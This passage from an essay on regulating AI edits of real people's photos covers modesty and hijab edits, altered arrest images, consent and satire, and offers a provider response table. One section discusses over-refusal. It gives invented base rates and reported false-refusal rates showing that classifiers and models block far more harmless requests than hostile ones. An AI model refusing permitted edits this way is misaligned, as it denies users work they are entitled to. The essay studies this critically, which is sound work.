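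The same reviewers rate an edit's potential harm from 0 to 3, assuming that viewers believe it. A 2 means the edit may substantively affect how people judge a person or event, which fits the crying picture. A picture of a woman in a long dress, if believed, would probably score 0 or 1. The assumption is wrong for DignifAI, because the post could insult her without anyone believing the dress was real.

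### When the maker admits the edit

DignifAI is open about its edits, so it falls outside the categories of false attribution and hidden distortion, which protect people from false beliefs. Three arguments might still justify including it.

Pictures often lose their captions when they are copied. Someone who reposts the gown picture alone as genuine makes a false attribution or a hidden distortion, whatever the original maker did. This is a reason to put a visible label inside the picture instead of underneath it, but neither category applies to the participant who kept the two versions together.

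A caption can also make a claim that the label leaves in place, as Ian Miles Cheong's did about a woman's father. But a rule on image editing is a clumsy way to deal with an insinuation he could have typed without any picture.

The third argument extends the category of borrowed likeness too far by including the campaign because it used women's faces to spread its message. The women did not seem to be endorsing modest dress. The campaign criticised them, as the cartoon criticises the minister, so a provider that counted the campaign as borrowing would have to count the cartoon too.

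So only imposed identity covers DignifAI, and in the United States that category has the weakest legal support of the four. Post and Rothman argue that a right of control is unconstitutional in public discourse, where people must be free to form their own opinions from public information. A right of dignity is little stronger there, because a claimant would have to prove actual malice, in effect that the speaker deliberately misled the public about her taking part in or endorsing the picture. Labeling the picture as altered defeats that claim. Courts sometimes treat highly degrading material as a purely private matter and protect it less, but mainly when it is sexual.

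Even laws against pornographic deepfakes have an uncertain legal basis. Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, points out that legislators write them as bans on forgeries, yet they also cover pictures that no reasonable viewer would believe. He thinks they are right to target such pictures, because the harm does not depend on deception. But that rationale makes them bans on outrageous expression, which American courts disfavour. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, also describes the rationale as "fraught with First Amendment uncertainty". If a ban on labelled fake nudes is open to challenge, a ban on labelled edits that put someone in a gown would be much easier to strike down.

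The wording of a ban also matters. Rothman notes that in 2025 a federal court struck down a California law on election deepfakes, partly because it discriminated by viewpoint and covered too little of the problem. A law against "modesty edits" would invite the same objection, because it would punish people who tell women to cover up but not those who tell them to uncover. The category of imposed identity avoids this by treating a stranger who adds a hijab the same as one who removes it.

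The First Amendment limits governments, so a company may forbid labelled edits that a legislature could not. The arguments for free speech still matter here, because a few companies now decide what most people can make with these tools. The category has firmer support in Europe. German law protects a person's image whether or not the picture is false, and Denmark already punishes "improper" manipulation of someone's picture. Bosher proposes a personality right for Britain that nobody could waive, with exceptions for free expression.

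### What the law would do about each incident

A woman whom DignifAI named and tagged could sue for appropriation in California. According to Rothman, the state's tort requires use of her identity, an advantage to the defendant "commercially or otherwise", lack of consent and a resulting injury. She could plausibly show all four, counting the attention the defendant gained as the advantage, and still lose on free-speech grounds. Elon Musk would probably lose in both California and Germany, but a little-known woman would probably win in Germany against whoever published the edit.

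No jurisdiction has settled how to treat the hijab edits. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's suit against xAI includes sexual images, so a court may never consider the hijab separately. Australian law names the removal of religious attire, but its condition about private circumstances is hard to apply to edits. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving 'Souls'?*, argues that English judges could extend the tort of misuse of private information to false depictions in intrusive deepfakes. That extension would plausibly cover an edit that exposes the hair of a woman who shows it only to her family. An edit that adds a hijab to a woman who doesn't wear one would be harder to cover, because it exposes nothing.

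Levy Armstrong has the clearest case under the categories but poor prospects in American courts. Minnesota does not recognise false light. *A Tort for the Digital Age* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2024) defends the tort and urges courts to use it against deepfakes, but confines it to matters that are genuinely private and not newsworthy, which would exclude the arrest of a well-known activist. In the Hill case, the Supreme Court allowed false-light claims over newsworthy subjects if the publisher knew of the falsehood. She could probably meet that test, but she would still have to overcome the federal government's protection from such suits. She would have a strong claim under the German reasoning about Sommer's face, because the change was hidden.

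*When Even the Truth Isn't Good Enough*, by Chance and Locke, describes an $18 million false light verdict in Florida against journalists who had reported the truth. The state's supreme court later overturned it. Critics of false light can cite this case, and it is a good reason to limit false attribution to edited pictures and not extend it to true photographs that give an unfortunate impression.

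Loiek has the strongest claim, because appropriation requires neither falsehood nor offence, her followers recognised her, and the accounts sold goods. She has no practical way to pursue it against anonymous people on Chinese apps. Suing a toolmaker would not be easy either. Tennessee's 2024 statute covers software only if its primary purpose is to produce a particular identifiable person's likeness without authorisation, so it does not cover a general tool for making video presenters.

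Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted Sommer's legal argument but left another court to decide the facts. He would almost certainly lose in the United States, because a jury is unlikely to find a slightly fuller chin highly offensive.

An American claimant who cannot find the maker might turn to the website that hosts the picture, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what users post. It does not protect them from intellectual property claims, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state's right of publicity counts as one. Goodyear argues that it should, because platforms would then have to remove an unlawful likeness after a complaint or risk liability. But the gown case would still fail in the growing number of courts and states that require a commercial use, unless they dropped that requirement, as he recommends.

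### Consent that a model cannot see

The best practical objection to all four categories is that an image model receives a face and a sentence, with no information about whose face it is or what that person agreed to. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* still recommends verifying consent for identity-sensitive edits, and *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) would require "explicit user consent" for portraits of identifiable people. That phrase shows the difficulty, since the user is often not the person in the portrait.

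Verified consent would not settle every case either. Rothman describes "deceptively-authorized" fakes, for which someone has permission on paper but the person shown never knowingly approved the use. Two voice actors recorded speech for the company Lovo, which told them the recordings were for research only. According to their lawsuit, Lovo then cloned their voices for its customers. Rothman adds that X's terms let the company adapt and modify whatever users upload. If that counted as consent, most of the women whom DignifAI and Grok's users targeted would have consented.

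Much of the scheme works without knowing who anyone is. An image editor can compare the pictures from before and after an edit, detect that the skin has become darker or that tears have appeared, and label the result. It can also respond to what the user says about the person. Depicted people can also identify themselves. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* recommends letting public and private people opt out and suppressing their identities on request. Grebe and colleagues mention methods that build a person's objection into the photograph. One, Mirage, adds changes meant to trigger an editing service's own moderation so that the service refuses to edit the picture.

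None of this stops a user who doesn't reveal their purpose, makes one plausible request and posts the result from another account. A provider can't detect that imposed identity in advance, and its policy should not claim that it can. In such cases, the category only helps the provider decide what to do when the woman complains.

### Satire and politics

Rothman thinks speech protections are weakest for fakes that are likely to deceive the public, and that fakes that deceive nobody and make a political comment have a much better claim to protection. A provider can make the same distinction. For false attribution and hidden distortion, a clear label should always be enough, whoever the target is. The White House would have broken neither rule if it had labeled its crying picture "edited".

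Imposed identity needs its own exception, because labelling an image doesn't remove the harm and politicians try to control how they look. The exception could cover realistic, labelled mockery of people who hold or seek public office or have comparable power. It would allow Musk's computer-generated suit. It would also allow a labelled picture of a minister in a headscarf that ridicules her immigration policy, though many people would find the picture ugly. Rules on hateful content would have to cover the worst of these images.

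Levy Armstrong is a hard case for this exception. She leads protests, so people may criticise and mock how she behaves at them, but she holds no office. A fair rule would let users make labelled jokes about what such a person does and says in public, but not about her ethnicity or body. An ordinary critic could then make a labelled picture of her weeping, but could not darken her skin.

### Refusals, priorities and clauses that already exist

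Suppose that one dress edit in 10,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches 90% of the hostile edits but wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Out of a million edits, it would stop 90 hostile ones and refuse 9,999 innocent ones, or about 111 innocent edits for each hostile one. These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures the filter would still refuse far more innocent edits than hostile ones, because few people who change a dress in a photograph mean harm.

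In text models, a wrong refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models wrongly refuse 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in an older harmless set and 15% to 45% in a newer, harder one. On another such set, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the false refusals came from the classifier. Opus 5 was, however, the only model tested that a provider's filter blocked at a substantial rate. Results may differ for image requests, but a classifier that looks for headscarves would be bad at determining why someone wants one, while a model that reads the conversation has at least some evidence of the reason.

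As an alternative to refusal, *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a system that repairs unsafe pictures after generation. This works when only part of the picture is the problem. If a user asks for a new jacket and the model also lightens their skin, software could restore the original tone. The gown picture has no such part to repair.

The new categories should not share a queue or penalties with sexual abuse. Otherwise, moderators handling disputes about long dresses could have less time for cases of children depicted in fake pornography. Automatic blocking, fast removal and account closures make sense for fake nudes, but most edits in the four categories call for a label or a reply to a complaint. Kugler and Pace's survey suggests that the public also sees a difference between fake nudes and other edits.

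Considering the depicted person could also help against sexual abuse. Fontana and colleagues want safeguards to consider how small edits, such as shorter hems and more open fits, cumulatively affect the real person. A system that compares the latest picture with the original as well as the previous version would detect a dress that shrinks or grows over six requests.

Another objection is that providers already forbid these edits, but their bans cover the brother's card as well as DignifAI. This is true of the consent clause in OpenAI's service terms. It is also true of *EditInfinity* (2025), which presents an experimental image editor and promises a usage agreement that bars "unauthorized alteration of real people's images".

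The objection is right that most of the categories could be examples under existing clauses. False attribution and hidden distortion fit under deception, borrowed likeness under impersonation or misuse of likeness, and most imposed identity under harassment. Two prohibitions would be new for a provider that now relies only on clauses about deception and harassment. One would cover a single, labelled, politely worded edit posted at a woman to correct her. The other would cover a concealed change that flatters someone, for which a label or a takedown is enough.

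### One request, several answers

In the request that opened the discussion, a user uploads a photograph of a woman on a beach and types, "Put her in a long gown with a high neck and sleeves, and remove her tattoos." The provider can comply, ask a question, add a visible label, refuse, or wait and act on a complaint. The table shows how further facts change the response to the same picture.

| What the provider learns | Response |
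|---|---|
| Nothing more | Comply, with an invisible watermark |
| The user says the photograph shows her | Comply |
| The card is for his sister's birthday | Comply |
| He wants to post it where strangers will see it | Ask who she is and whether she knows; add a visible label |
| He wants it to pass for a genuine photograph | Refuse to make it without a visible label |
| He writes that she needs to learn some modesty | Refuse |
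| He says she has not agreed and would hate it | Refuse |
| He sends forty women's photographs with the same instruction | Refuse, and limit the account |
| The woman finds the picture and complains | Remove it, and stop further edits of her photograph |

With no other facts, the provider should comply. Most people who make this request are trying on clothes, planning a costume or joking with a friend, and nothing in the photograph suggests otherwise. The invisible watermark does not inconvenience them and helps investigators later.

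Asking users "Is this you?" is worthwhile only if the answer could change what happens next. Asking before every edit would train people to click yes. The question is useful when the user mentions posting the picture, and a user who lies gives the provider a clear reason to close the account. The provider might ask earlier if the instruction were to remove a hijab, because a woman who wears one in public is more likely to mind that edit than another woman is to mind having her dress lengthened. A Muslim woman editing her own photograph could continue after answering one question.

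The label deals with deception, so it fits the user who wants an audience but shows no hostility. It would matter more for a photograph of an arrest. There, a provider could reasonably refuse to add tears even with a label, unless the user explained why they wanted the edit, as a reporter testing the tool could.

The user's remark about modesty changes the answer because it shows an aim directed at the woman, which the picture alone did not. Labeling the image as edited would not help, since he may be happy to admit the edit. Someone who wants to shame a stranger can leave out such a remark, but forty photographs are harder to hide. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* recommends limiting how many edits a user can make. A count of the different faces edited under one instruction would be a better signal of a campaign than any single picture. A costume designer working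 with forty actors would also trigger this check, and should be able to explain the edits to a person.

When the woman complains, most of the uncertainty disappears. She can prove that the face is hers, as Google lets people do for pictures made in Gemini, and say that she did not agree to the edit. She should not have to show that a gown is offensive or that she lost work because of it. The provider can delete its copy, block new edits of the photograph and warn the user, but it can't remove copies he has already posted on another company's site. To get those removed, she needs that site to accept the same complaint.

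If a woman objects to a stranger's edited picture of her in a gown, her objection should usually decide the matter, because nobody loses much if the stranger can't keep it. A minister's complaint about a labelled joke should not be decisive, because if a complaint alone were enough to remove a picture, politicians would soon use complaints to remove jokes about themselves.
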